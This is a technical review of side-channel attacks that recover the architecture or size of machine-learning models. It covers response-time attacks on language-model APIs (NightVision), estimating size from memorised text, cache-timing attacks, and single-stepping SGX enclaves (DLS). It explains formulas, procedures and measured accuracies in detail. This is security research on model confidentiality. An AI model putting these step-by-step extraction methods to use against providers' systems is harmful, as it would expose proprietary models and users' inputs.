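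The substitute may even compute a different function from the target. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) distinguish a substitute's accuracy (how often it is right) from its fidelity (how often it gives the same answer as the target). Duddu and colleagues report only accuracy, but two networks that are right on 88.03% and 86.06% of the same images could disagree on as many as 26% of them.

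Other research is divided on whether an attacker needs to know the target's architecture to copy its behaviour. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* reports several studies in which substitutes worked better when they were at least as deep as the target. If so, a depth estimate gives the attacker a useful minimum, although they could also just choose a very deep network. Oliynyk and colleagues found that matching the target's architecture is not always best. When they copied a 34-layer network using 1,000 queries, an 18-layer substitute reached 82.3% accuracy and a 34-layer one reached 79.4%. With 45,000 queries, the 34-layer substitute was more accurate, at 96.7% compared with 95.3%. They recommend choosing a substitute to suit the attacker's data instead of the target's architecture.

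Duddu himself later gave the timing attack a modest rating. *AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) models the probability that different attacks reveal a given amount of information, and it puts timing alone most probably in the "low" category. Adding timing to the resource-intensive attack based on the model's answers changed none of the probabilities, because that attack already reveals the number of layers. Timing's main advantage was that it needed fewer resources. These figures reflect the researchers' assumptions about each attack, not new experiments, but the reasoning is sound.

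### What the attack implies for enclaves

Duddu and colleagues discuss SGX only briefly. Citing MLCapsule, they write that trusted hardware can protect a model's confidentiality and integrity when the model moves to the user's system. They list this with several other defences and conclude that "none of these approaches can help to mitigate timing side channels". They argue this without having tested it by running a network in an enclave.

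Their reason is that all these defences target attacks that use the model's prediction scores. This is wrong for SGX, which stops the host from reading the enclave's memory. The conclusion still holds, because hiding a computation's contents doesn't change how long it takes, and Intel leaves protection against side channels to the enclave's developer.

MLCapsule's own measurements support the argument. Hanzlik and colleagues timed dense layers of five sizes, and the results show how strongly running time depends on layer size:

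| Dense layer | Weights | Ordinary code (ms) | In the enclave (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 0.020 | 0.234 |
| 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 0.062 | 0.865 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,576 | 0.244 | 4.035 |
| 2048 × 2048 | 4,194,304 | 1.090 | 26.940 |
| 4096 × 4096 | 16,777,216 | 4.648 | 96.823 |

Each row's layer has four times as many weights as the one above and takes between 3.6 and 6.7 times as long in the enclave. The enclave also increases the absolute differences in time between layers, because decrypting the weights takes extra time that grows with the size of the layer. The two smallest layers differ by 0.04 milliseconds in ordinary code and by 0.63 milliseconds in the enclave, about fifteen times as much. The enclave therefore makes the size of a dense layer easier to measure, unless it also makes timings proportionally noisier.

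Hanzlik and colleagues report only averages, not how much individual runs varied. They were also timing their own code, not attacking someone else's. Still, the gaps between rows are so large that a user could probably place an unknown square layer between two of these sizes after a few runs. A layer's shape is harder to determine, since a 1024 × 4096 layer has the same number of weights as a 2048 × 2048 one.

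Several weaknesses of the 2018 attack disappear when the model runs on the user's own computer. The user has the target's exact processor and can time known neural networks in an enclave on the same machine, with no network delay to subtract. The user can also get the processor-time measurement that a remote caller could not take, because the operating system records how much processor time the enclave's program uses.

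A user who measures only the total running time remains uncertain about width, but an MLCapsule user can time each layer separately. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that uses such timings as a final check. The attacker first estimates each layer's dimensions from its memory traffic, then discards any combination of dimensions whose number of multiplications doesn't fit the time that layer took.

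## NightVision: estimating a language model's depth and size from response times

Duddu and colleagues timed small image classifiers on their own server. NightVision, an attack that Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, applies the same idea to large language models with far less access. The attacker is an ordinary caller who also receives the probability of every token in the answer. With this access, NightVision estimates a model's depth L (its number of layers), its width d and its total number of parameters. The width, or hidden dimension, is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

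### Prefill and decoding

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, reusing stored results from earlier tokens. Longer prompts mainly lengthen prefill, and longer answers lengthen decoding.

A caller can time prefill almost on its own by sending a long prompt and asking for a one-token answer. No further decoding follows, so the total response time is the time to first token. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) timed commercial services this way in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, and say that most or all of them let the caller limit answer length. The prompt must be long because the time to first token also includes network delay and other fixed delays, which would be much larger than the prefill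 time of a short prompt.

### From response time to depth

NightVision describes the time to first token with a simple formula:

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α.

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The square comes from attention, the step in which a layer compares each token with every token before it. Doubling the prompt length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Each comparison takes work proportional to the width d, and each of the L layers repeats the process. The factor β converts this work into seconds and depends on the GPU, the software and the numerical precision. The constant α is the time spent on everything that takes equally long for any prompt.

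The formula leaves out the rest of each layer, which multiplies each token's numbers by matrices of weights. That work is proportional to ℓd², so it grows more slowly with prompt length than attention does, and attention eventually overtakes it. By Ellis and colleagues' rule of thumb, this happens at about 16,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Their procedure uses prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens for this model, and at that length the omitted work would still take roughly a third of the time.

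The attacker estimates β and α by timing open models whose depth and width are public. When the measured times T are plotted against the known values of Lℓ²d, the points should lie near a straight line with slope β and intercept α, which the attacker fits by linear regression. Ellis and colleagues used 24 prompt lengths per model and sent 100 requests at each. They discarded the most extreme times, averaged the rest, and fitted the line mainly to the longer prompts.

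As an example with invented timings, suppose that β is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds and that the target has a width of 4,096. It takes 0.77 seconds to respond to a prompt of 16,000 tokens and 2.78 seconds for one of 32,000. The difference is 2.01 seconds, while ℓ² grows by 32,000² − 16,000² = 7.68 × 10⁸. The depth is therefore

L ≈ 2.01 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 7.68 × 10⁸ × 4,096) ≈ 32.

Taking the difference removes α and any constant network delay, which the 2018 attack would have had to estimate separately.

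The timings determine only the product of depth L and width d, so an error in the width carries over to the depth. If the attacker's estimate of d for a 32-layer model is 23% too low, at 3,154 instead of 4,096, the estimated depth is 32 / 0.77 ≈ 41.6 layers, which is 30% too high. An attacker with no width estimate could confuse quite different models. The products for Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers of width 3,584) and Qwen3-4B (36 layers of width 2,560) differ by only 8%, although the first model has nearly twice as many parameters.

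### From depth to parameter count

The parameter count follows from the depth and width if the attacker assumes a standard design. For a model built like Llama, with a vocabulary of V tokens, NightVision's default formula is approximately

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld².

The first term counts the weights in the two tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. The second counts the weights in the layers. Each layer has about 2.5d² weights for attention and 10.5d² for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the formula gives 1.05 + 6.98 = 8.03 billion weights, which matches the true figure.

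Because the width estimate is 23% too low and the depth estimate is 30% too high, the formula gives about 6.2 billion parameters, which is 23% too low. The errors partly cancel because the timings determine the product of depth and width, L × d, which leaves the parameter count P proportional to d.

The default formula is much less accurate for a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.4 billion for any one token. Even when given the model's true depth and width, the formula estimates its size at about 3.2 billion parameters.

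### Estimating the width

The width comes from a separate attack that does not use timing. In its last step, a language model turns a list of d numbers, where d is the width, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If an attacker puts these scores in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, at most d rows are independent and the others are combinations of them. Counting the independent rows reveals d. Most commercial services now give a probability only for the token the model picked, so the attacker has to repeat the prompts until the same tokens have turned up for many of them. Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 short prompts of random characters, which spread the model's probability over many possible next tokens, and drew up to a million samples from each. Rounding errors make the count less exact, and too few samples can make the estimate too low.

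This repetition makes the width far more expensive to estimate than the depth. The timing measurements take about 10 million tokens per model, and using more barely improves the result for models above three billion parameters. The width attack takes between 100 billion and a trillion tokens, with a median of about 400 billion. At ten cents per million tokens, the timing measurements would cost about $1 and the median width attack about $40,000. An earlier attack found the width with 12 to 190 times fewer tokens, but it relied on features that most providers have since removed.

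### How accurate the estimates were

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, whose architectures they could look up. They had developed the method on seven others. NightVision's estimates of width were off by an average of 23% across all 32 models and 9% for the mixture-of-experts models.

The errors in depth and parameter count depend on whether the calculation used the estimated width or the true one. These are the averages for the larger models, from about three billion parameters upwards:

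| Quantity | Error with estimated width | Error with true width |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 40% | – |
| Depth | 25% | about 50% |
| Parameters | 65% | about 50% |

The headline figure of 53% for depth and parameter count is close to the last column. Oddly, the depth is more accurate when the width is wrong. The two sets of results may cover different models, and errors in width and timing may partly cancel, but Ellis and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also describe the last column inconsistently, as assuming the true width in one chart's caption but as using the estimated width in the accompanying text.

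Accuracy varied widely between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the depth estimate was off by 16% and the parameter count by 14%, while for Qwen3-8B the errors were 35% and 30%. For models with fewer than three billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%, probably because attention on long prompts no longer accounts for most of the processing time.

Even the better depth figure is weak evidence that timing helps. Of the 19 test models with at least three billion parameters, 18 have between 28 and 48 layers. Guessing 32 layers for all 19 would give an average error of about 17%. A more demanding test would include models with a wider range of depths. The largest test model without experts had 8.2 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger models of that kind.

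### From test servers to commercial services

A single value of β does not fit every kind of model. In some layers, the Qwen 3.5 models replace attention with a method whose computation grows only linearly with prompt length. These models follow a line with a different slope, so the attacker would have to identify the model family first. Two Granite models caused large errors because they accept at most 4,096 tokens. By the same rule of thumb, attention in the larger one would exceed the other work only at about 14,600 tokens.

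The attacker also needs a β that suits the target's hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues tried fitting the formula on NVIDIA H200 GPUs and correcting it for A100s, but the average error stayed at about 50%. Their correction compares how fast a group of models runs on each system, without using the target models' depths. This works if the same models run on both systems, as they did in the experiment. If a provider's models were on average twice as deep as the attacker's reference models, the correction would treat the extra depth as slower hardware and halve every estimate. The attacker could avoid this if the provider also hosted some open models on the same hardware.

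Ellis and colleagues did not test a commercial service, and they sent their requests one at a time. A commercial service may skip part of the prefill by reusing stored results when a prompt begins like a recent one. Gu and colleagues detected such caching at 8 of the 17 providers they tested in September and October 2024. NightVision's test prompts repeat a fixed passage, so many responses from these services could come back too quickly. An attacker could prevent this by writing each prompt in random letters, as Gu and colleagues did when they wanted to avoid the cache.

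Other customers' requests are a bigger problem. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 concurrent requests. The median time to first token was 2.9 seconds in normal operation and 20.8 seconds in the GPU's confidential mode, mainly because the server reached its maximum load sooner in that mode. A caller who did not know how busy the server was could easily mistake such a delay for a sign of a much deeper model. Measuring at quiet times and keeping only the fastest responses would help. Using the server's own timings would also help, because they exclude the network delay. Gu and colleagues found these timings in the responses of more than half the services they tested, often in undocumented fields.

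Gu and colleagues have already used response times to find evidence that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, is a "decoder-only" model, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model responded faster to prompts that shared a beginning with an earlier prompt but ended differently. A service can reuse its results for a shared beginning only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones, as decoder-only models do. Determining whether a model has this property is much easier than determining how many layers it has.

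### Why an enclave would not stop the attack

An enclave hides the contents of the server's memory, but NightVision never reads that memory. Inside an enclave, prefill would still take longer for a deeper model. The width attack would also work as before, because it uses only the service's answers, which would stay the same.

Protected hardware slows responses. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for running AI models in isolated hardware, reports measurements of Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 GPU with and without the GPU's confidential mode. That mode increased the time to first token by 38% for a 32-token prompt, but by only 11% for a 1,024-token prompt. Encrypting data sent to and from the GPU causes the largest relative slowdown on short requests, where the GPU has little computing to do. NightVision's prompts are much longer, so the relative slowdown would probably be smaller still.

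Any fixed part of the delay would change only α, which does not affect the depth estimate. Protection might also change β, but an attacker could rent the same protected hardware and measure β there. To hide the signal, the provider would have to delay its responses deliberately, as *Mirage* does to hide whether a prompt was in the cache.

### Estimating size without a clock

Hiding response times would not completely hide a model's size, because larger models tend to memorise more text. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. The 19 calibration models did not use a mixture-of-experts design and had between 8 and 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each one in turn and predicted its size from the others, every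 prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

For mixture-of-experts models, this method gives only a minimum size. The minimum was correct for all 16 open models of this kind, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić also tested 21 commercial models and estimated, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 at least 111 billion. Testing each model took 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens, so it costs about as much as NightVision's timing measurements.

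*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts rather than from response times. Li calibrated the method on 93 open models, and its 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Li considers this less precise than estimates based on a service's speed and price, which are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

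The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. It also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that different scoring choices moved the estimate between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper gives ranges instead of single figures.

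Neither method reveals a model's depth or width. Both rely on the content of the answers, which enclaves and added delays leave unchanged. A provider could train its model to forget famous texts, and Nikolić acknowledges that the method would then underestimate the model's size.

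## Cache timing: what a program on the same processor can learn

A program running on the same processor as the model can learn more by timing its own reads from memory than a caller, who can only time the model's answers. Each read is faster or slower depending on what the model has just done, because the two programs share a cache.

### Two ways to watch a shared cache

A cache keeps copies of recently used memory in 64-byte lines. Each piece of memory can go into only one small group of lines, called a set. Yarom and Falkner (2014), in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, timed memory reads on a four-core Intel processor. Reads from the fastest cache took about 44 processor cycles, including measurement overhead, and reads from main memory mostly took 270 to 290. A program can therefore tell from a single timed read whether a piece of data was in the cache.

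Yarom and Falkner's attack, Flush+Reload, requires the spy program and its target to share a page of memory. Sharing is common because operating systems save space by keeping one copy of a library's code for all the programs that use it. Some hypervisors also merge identical pages that belong to different virtual machines. The spy program removes one line of the shared code from every cache, waits briefly and reads it again. If the read is fast, the target has used that line in the meantime. Yarom and Falkner ran the attack between two virtual machines and recovered an average of 96.7% of the bits of a secret key from a single signature or decryption.

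Prime+Probe works without shared memory. The spy fills a cache set with its own data, waits, and reads the data back. If the read is slow, another program has used the set and pushed out some of the spy's data. This is less precise than Flush+Reload, because many memory addresses map to the same set and the spy cannot tell which of them the other program used. In *Last-level cache side-channel attacks are practical* (2015), Liu, Yarom and colleagues used Prime+Probe between virtual machines on different cores.

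### From loop counts to layer sizes

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) uses both methods to recover the architecture of image classifiers running on a CPU. The spy counts calls to two routines in the matrix multiplication library.

Software commonly computes a convolutional layer by multiplying two matrices. One contains the filters, and the other contains the patches of the input that the filters cover. Three numbers give the sizes of these matrices:

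- *m* is the number of positions in the output (width × height).
- *k* is the number of weights in one filter (filter width × filter height × input channels).
- *n* is the number of filters.

Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so the library cuts them into blocks and works through the blocks in nested loops. The larger the matrix, the more passes each loop makes. On the test machine, the open-source library OpenBLAS used blocks of 512 for *m* and 256 for *k*, and copied the filters in strips of 24. Anyone can look up these sizes in the source code. Before multiplying, the library copies each block into a buffer, using one routine for the input and another for the filters. The spy monitors these two routines.

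For example, one layer of VGG-16 applies 256 filters of size 3 × 3 to an input with 128 channels and produces a 56 × 56 output. Its matrix dimensions are *m* = 3,136, *k* = 1,152 and *n* = 256, so OpenBLAS splits *m* into seven blocks, *k* into five blocks and *n* into eleven strips. The spy would see one input copy, eleven filter copies and then six more input copies, and this sequence would occur five times.

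Seven blocks could mean any *m* from 3,073 to 3,584. To narrow this down, the spy also times the passes. OpenBLAS divides what is left at the end evenly between the last two passes, so in this case it processes five full blocks of 512 and two of 288. If time is proportional to block size, each of the last two passes takes 288/512 = 56.25% as long as a full one, and the spy can calculate

m ≈ 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136.

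The same method gives *k* = 1,152. For *n*, eleven strips of 24 make 264, which is rounded to 256 because Yan and colleagues assume that designers choose multiples of 64. The previous layer had 128 filters, so this layer has 128 input channels and its filters are √(1,152 / 128) = 3 units wide.

The method gives only a range when *m* or *k* is no more than twice the block size, but that range is often enough to work out the value. In one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, Yan and colleagues could narrow *k* only to between 68 and 384. They had measured about 118 filters in the previous layer, which gave them the number of input channels. Because *k* must be the number of input channels times a square number, the only possible value was 118, which means a 1 × 1 filter.

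ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The addition takes time, so a longer gap between two multiplications suggests a shortcut. This did not work for two of the network's four module types, where the matrices were small and the gaps too short. The attack also cannot distinguish a pooling layer from a convolution that skips positions, because both shrink the output in the same way.

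### How far the search space shrank

The 2018 timing attack estimated only a network's depth, which for deep networks ruled out few of the possible designs. Cache Telepathy measures each layer, and leaves far fewer candidates:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | over 5.4 × 10¹² | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| Intel MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
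| Intel MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The starting figure for VGG-16 is 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², because each of five layers has 352 options (32 filter counts times 11 filter sizes). VGG-16 has more than five layers, but many are repeats, and Yan and colleagues counted each distinct kind once. They also counted each of the four module types in ResNet-50 once. A complete network could therefore have more candidates than the table shows.

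The attack was less effective on MKL, Intel's library, which handles small matrices with a simpler loop that Prime+Probe could not trace. Most of the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates come from one ResNet module, and excluding that module leaves 41,472.

An attacker still has to find the right candidate, for instance by training each one and comparing the results. Assuming two days of GPU time per network at $3 an hour, Yan and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2,000 for the 16 VGG candidates and $74,000 for the 512 ResNet ones. With MKL and Flush+Reload, the ResNet search would cost over $884,000.

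The test conditions favoured the attacker. The network ran on a single thread of a four-core workstation, and the spy program ran on another core under the same operating system. An attacker in a public cloud would first have to get a program onto the same chip as the model.

### DeepCache: networks without a shared library

Cache Telepathy requires the attacker to know the library's code in advance. Many companies now use compilers that turn a network into a standalone program, generating separate code for each layer. Such a program has no shared library for Flush+Reload to monitor, and the attacker does not know where its important routines are.

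*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) identifies a model's layers by the patterns they leave in the cache. The compiler arranges a layer's loops to suit its type and size, so different layers leave different patterns. The attacker compiles many known layers with the same compiler and records their patterns using Prime+Probe. One neural network learns to recognise the patterns despite noise, and another finds where each pattern ends so that the attacker can count the repetitions. The attacker then matches each of the target's layers to the closest one in a database of known layers.

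Liu and colleagues collected 372 layers and other operations from 30 image classifiers, and tested the attack on VGG16 and ResNet18, which they had left out of the training data. They used two compilers, TVM and Glow. By monitoring part of the last-level cache, they identified at least 95% of the layer types and 92% of the settings, such as filter size, for every combination of network and compiler. They identified all the layer types and settings in the networks compiled with Glow.

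The smaller cache inside each core gave worse results, with as few as 72% of the settings correct, although attacks on that cache are usually easier. This was partly because Glow's code was inefficient. In one example, a loop read 1,024 lines of data through a cache that holds 512, so every set looked busy and the pattern disappeared. The last-level cache was large enough for the pattern to remain visible.

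The attack picks the closest match from a database, so it can identify a layer exactly only if the attacker has already recorded one like it. It therefore works better on standard architectures than on a company's own unusual ones, which are the most worth hiding.

### What SGX changes

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran their attacks against an enclave. Park and colleagues list both attacks, along with two other cache attacks, DeepRecon and GANRED, among the architecture-recovery attacks that do not consider TEE protection. How well these attacks would work against SGX has to be judged from how SGX handles the cache.

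SGX does not allow an enclave to share its memory pages. This rules out Flush+Reload and therefore DeepRecon, which relies only on Flush+Reload. Under SGX, the processor also clears its store of recent address translations when it switches between the enclave and other code, so a spy cannot detect them afterward. The processor's performance counters, which can record events such as cache misses, do not update while an enclave is running.

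Prime+Probe remains possible because the data caches are still shared and the processor does not clear them when it interrupts an enclave. Memory encryption doesn't prevent the attack, because an enclave uses the cache like any other program.

Moghimi, Irazoqui and Eisenbarth (2017) argued in *CacheZoom* that SGX makes cache attacks stronger, because the attacker may now control the operating system. Normally, a spy program needs about 2,000 cycles to check one set of the last-level cache, while another program can finish an AES encryption in a few hundred, so the spy program can check at most once per encryption. A hostile operating system can instead interrupt the enclave after every few memory accesses and check the small cache inside the core each time. It can also reduce noise by fixing the processor's frequency and moving all other programs to other cores.

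Moghimi and colleagues did this on a laptop with an attack called CacheZoom. Only 4 of the cache's 64 sets were too noisy to use, and they recovered AES keys with 90% probability after observing 12 to 15 encryptions. Some AES software loads all its lookup tables into the cache before each round of encryption to hide its memory accesses. This helped the attack, because the bursts of loading showed where each round began.

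*A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) also concludes that enclaves appear more vulnerable to cache attacks than ordinary software, because SGX assumes a more powerful attacker. CacheZoom targeted an encryption key, but a neural network is in some ways easier to observe. Its matrix multiplications last much longer than an AES encryption and repeat the same steps many times, so even a slow spy program can follow them. The extra precision would probably help most with small layers, which Cache Telepathy had trouble measuring.

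### Newer server processors

Newer Xeon server processors, which still offer SGX, have a non-inclusive last-level cache. On older chips this cache is inclusive, meaning it holds a copy of everything in the cores' private caches. When a spy program pushes a line out of the shared cache, the line also disappears from the private caches. The other program then has to fetch it again, which the spy program can detect.

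Newer Xeons have non-inclusive caches, so a frequently used line can stay in a core's private cache after it has left the shared last-level cache. According to Park and colleagues, this makes attacks through the last-level cache less effective. Cache Telepathy is likely to work less well on these processors because it monitors code inside tight loops, which the processor uses constantly. Non-inclusive caches give less protection against a hostile operating system, which can run the spying program on the enclave's own core and monitor that core's private cache directly, as CacheZoom does.

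Attacks through the last-level cache are still possible on these processors. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, demonstrated one against an SGX enclave on an Ice Lake Xeon. They recovered part of a user's input, and assumed that the model's architecture did not need hiding.

The attack targeted an embedding table, which converts words or categories into lists of numbers that a network can process. The table has one row for each possible input, so anyone who learns which row the enclave reads also learns the input. In a language model, that would be a word or part of a word in the prompt. In a system that recommends products, it might be the user's gender or latest purchase.

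The enclave held a table of 256 rows, and the spy program ran on a different core. The spy program timed its own reads from the cache sets corresponding to different rows, averaging ten measurements for each. The reads were noticeably slower for row 2, the row the enclave had used.

In this small demonstration, Umar and colleagues monitored only 25 cache sets and used the table's physical address to find the right ones faster. An ordinary program would not normally know that address, but a malicious operating system could find it. They also assumed that the attacker could tell when the lookup began. To prevent the leak, they propose calculating each list of numbers instead of looking it up, so that the enclave's memory accesses no longer depend on the input.

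## DNN Latency Sequencing: recovering an architecture from inside SGX

Park and colleagues presented DNN Latency Sequencing (DLS) at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. The attack recovers the architecture of a network while it runs inside SGX, whereas the researchers who recovered architectures through cache timing did not attack an enclave. In DLS, the attacker is the host, who times the enclave's instructions one by one.

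### Timing one instruction at a time

An operating system uses a timer to share the processor among programs. When the timer runs out, the processor pauses the current program and hands control back to the operating system. This normally happens a few hundred times a second. Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx (2017), in *SGX-Step*, showed that a host can make the timer so short that an enclave completes only one instruction between interruptions:

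1. The host starts the timer and resumes the enclave.
2. The timer runs out while the enclave is executing its next instruction.
3. The processor finishes that instruction, leaves the enclave and hands control to the host.
4. The host records how long this took and starts again.

The host cannot see the instruction or its data, but it can time each step. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the original tests of this method, on enclaves that executed several hundred thousand instructions, more than 97% of interrupts let the enclave advance by exactly one instruction. The rest came too early, before the enclave had executed another instruction, and none came so late that the enclave executed two. The host can discard the early interrupts, because the processor marks a page of code as used only after the enclave has executed something on it.

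*Nemesis* (2018), by the same three researchers, explains what the times reveal. A processor finishes its current instruction before it handles an interrupt, so a slow instruction delays the interrupt. Suppose that entering and leaving the enclave takes 9,000 processor cycles. A one-cycle addition then gives a reading of 9,001, and a 30-cycle division gives 9,030. The host now has a long list of times instead of one total running time. According to Constable and colleagues, such a list can reveal the kind of instruction, whether its data was in the cache and sometimes something about the values.

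*Nemesis* demonstrated this on small programs, such as a binary search. A neural network executes millions of instructions, and the attacker wants to identify its layers, not individual additions and divisions. DLS uses the times to identify functions, then smaller pieces of code, and finally layers and their sizes.

### Cleaning up the timings

A single reading is almost useless because most instructions take only a few cycles, and the time to enter and leave the enclave varies by much more. In an illustration in the DLS paper, three runs give readings of 9,273, 9,733 and 9,317, apparently in cycles, for the same point in the program.

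In DLS, the attacker therefore runs the network repeatedly and averages the readings for each instruction. An occasional missed instruction would shift every reading after it. To keep the runs aligned, the attacker also records which memory page the enclave uses at each step, which the host can see. If two runs show three instructions on a page and a third run shows only two, the attacker averages the first two runs for that page and ignores the third.

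### From times to functions

Neural network libraries contain separate functions for tasks such as multiplying matrices or normalising a layer's output. Each function repeats its own sequence of fast and slow instructions. Stretches of fewer than about five instructions are too similar to tell apart, but longer ones have recognisable patterns.

The attacker first runs many known networks with the same library and labels each timing with the function that produced it. A neural network trained on these labeled timings then processes the target's trace in segments of, for example, 500 timings and assigns each timing to a function. Functions with similar timing patterns share a label. Park and colleagues used 33 labels for Darknet, an open-source library written in C.

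The attacker next removes the repetitions. If the recogniser assigns a few dozen timings to function f1, several thousand to f2 and a few hundred to f3, the result is simply f1-f2-f3. The attacker compares this sequence with those of known layers. In the paper's example, there are three possibilities:

| Layer | Sequence of functions |
|---|---|
| Convolution with ReLU | f1-f2-f3 |
| Convolution with ELU | f1-f2-f4 |
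| Dense layer | f1-f5-f6-f7 |

ReLU and ELU are activation functions, which a layer applies to each of its results. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ELU replaces them with values on a smooth curve. The sequence f1-f2-f3 matches only the first row, so the layer is a convolution with ReLU.

If a recognition error produces f1-f8-f3, which matches no row, the attacker picks the row that needs the fewest changes. One replacement turns the sequence into a convolution with ReLU, while the other rows need two and three changes. An error in the last position is more harmful because f1-f2-f9 is one change away from both kinds of convolution. The attacker would still know the layer's type but not its activation function.

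In Darknet, the sequence also reveals some of a convolution's settings. The library calls a function that rearranges the input into a matrix, but skips it when the filters are 1 × 1. It calls another function only if the layer normalises its output. The main program runs a short piece of its own code before each layer, so the attacker can tell where each layer starts and count the layers.

### From functions to loop counts

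Function sequences do not reveal most layer sizes. A convolution with 64 filters calls the same functions as one with 32, but repeats some loops more often. To count these repetitions, DLS divides each function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor always enters at the beginning and leaves at the end, such as the body of a loop.

One of the paper's examples is a function that adds a number to each output of a dense layer. Its loop runs once per output. If the attacker recovers the sequence

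b1-b2-b3-b2-b3-b2-b3-b4,

the block b3 occurs three times, so the layer has three outputs.

A rough count of instructions would often give the same answer. If b1 and b4 together have 18 instructions and each pass through b2 and b3 has 14, then three passes produce 18 + 3 × 14 = 60 timings and four passes produce 74. The attacker would only need to know where the function starts and ends. But some readings are missing and some functions have several branches, so DLS also compares the timings themselves.

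It does this with a hidden semi-Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of unseen states that each last for several observations. Here the states are the basic blocks and the observations are the timings. Each possible sequence of blocks gets a score, which is the product of two factors for every block:

- The *transition* factor is zero if the program cannot go from the previous block to this one. All the transitions that the program allows get the same value.
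- The *similarity* factor is higher the closer the observed timings are to the average timings for that block in the training runs.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring sequence without trying every one. After b3, for example, the program can only go back to b2 or on to b4, so the attacker only has to compare the next timings with those two patterns.

An attacker can recover some sizes without this step from TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for phones and other small devices. Its convolution code has nested loops over the filter's height, its width and the input channels. The innermost loop calls a small function twice. Few instructions run between one pass and the next, but more run when the code moves to a new row of the filter. The attacker can work out the filter size by counting the short and long gaps.

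### From loop counts to layer sizes

Some loop counts equal a size the attacker wants, such as the number of filters. Other sizes have to be calculated. For example, if a loop runs once for each weight in a filter, the attacker can work out the filter's size from that count and the number of input channels, as in Cache Telepathy.

No loop count directly gives the stride, which is the number of positions that a filter moves at each step. DLS calculates it from the other sizes:

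stride = (input + 2 × padding − filter) / (output − 1).

Here input, filter and output are widths, and padding is the number of zeros the software adds at each edge of the picture. A filter of width 3 on a 32-pixel picture with padding of 1 can move 32 + 2 − 3 = 31 positions to the right from the left edge. If the output is 16 wide, the filter took 15 steps, and 31 / 15 ≈ 2.07. The stride must be a whole number, so it is 2, with one position left over at the end.

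This calculation requires the padding, but the paper's formula for the padding requires the stride. The attacker can usually find both values by trying small whole numbers. In the example, a stride of 1 would give an output at least 30 wide, which is far too large. With a stride of 2, padding of 0, 1 or 2 gives an output 15, 16 or 17 wide, so only padding of 1 fits.

### How well the attack worked

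Park and colleagues tested DLS on a desktop with an Intel i7-10700, from the last generation of Core processors that had SGX. They generated 300 random networks to train the attack and 100 more as targets, and averaged 50 runs of each target. They repeated the test with three libraries: Darknet, TensorFlow Lite and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime.

| Library | Average accuracy | Worst network | Best network |
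|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 100% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 100% |

In the slides for their talk, Park and colleagues define accuracy as the share of components identified correctly, and the table shows the average across the 100 Darknet networks. A component can be a layer's type or one of its settings. An accuracy of 97.3% therefore does not mean that DLS fully recovered 97 of the networks. At that accuracy, a network with 40 components would have about one error on average. If errors were independent, only about a third of such networks would be entirely correct, though more would be if the errors clustered in a few networks.

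Accuracy varied considerably between settings. A dash means that Park and colleagues report no result for that setting.

| Component | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer type | 96–100% | 100% | 100% |
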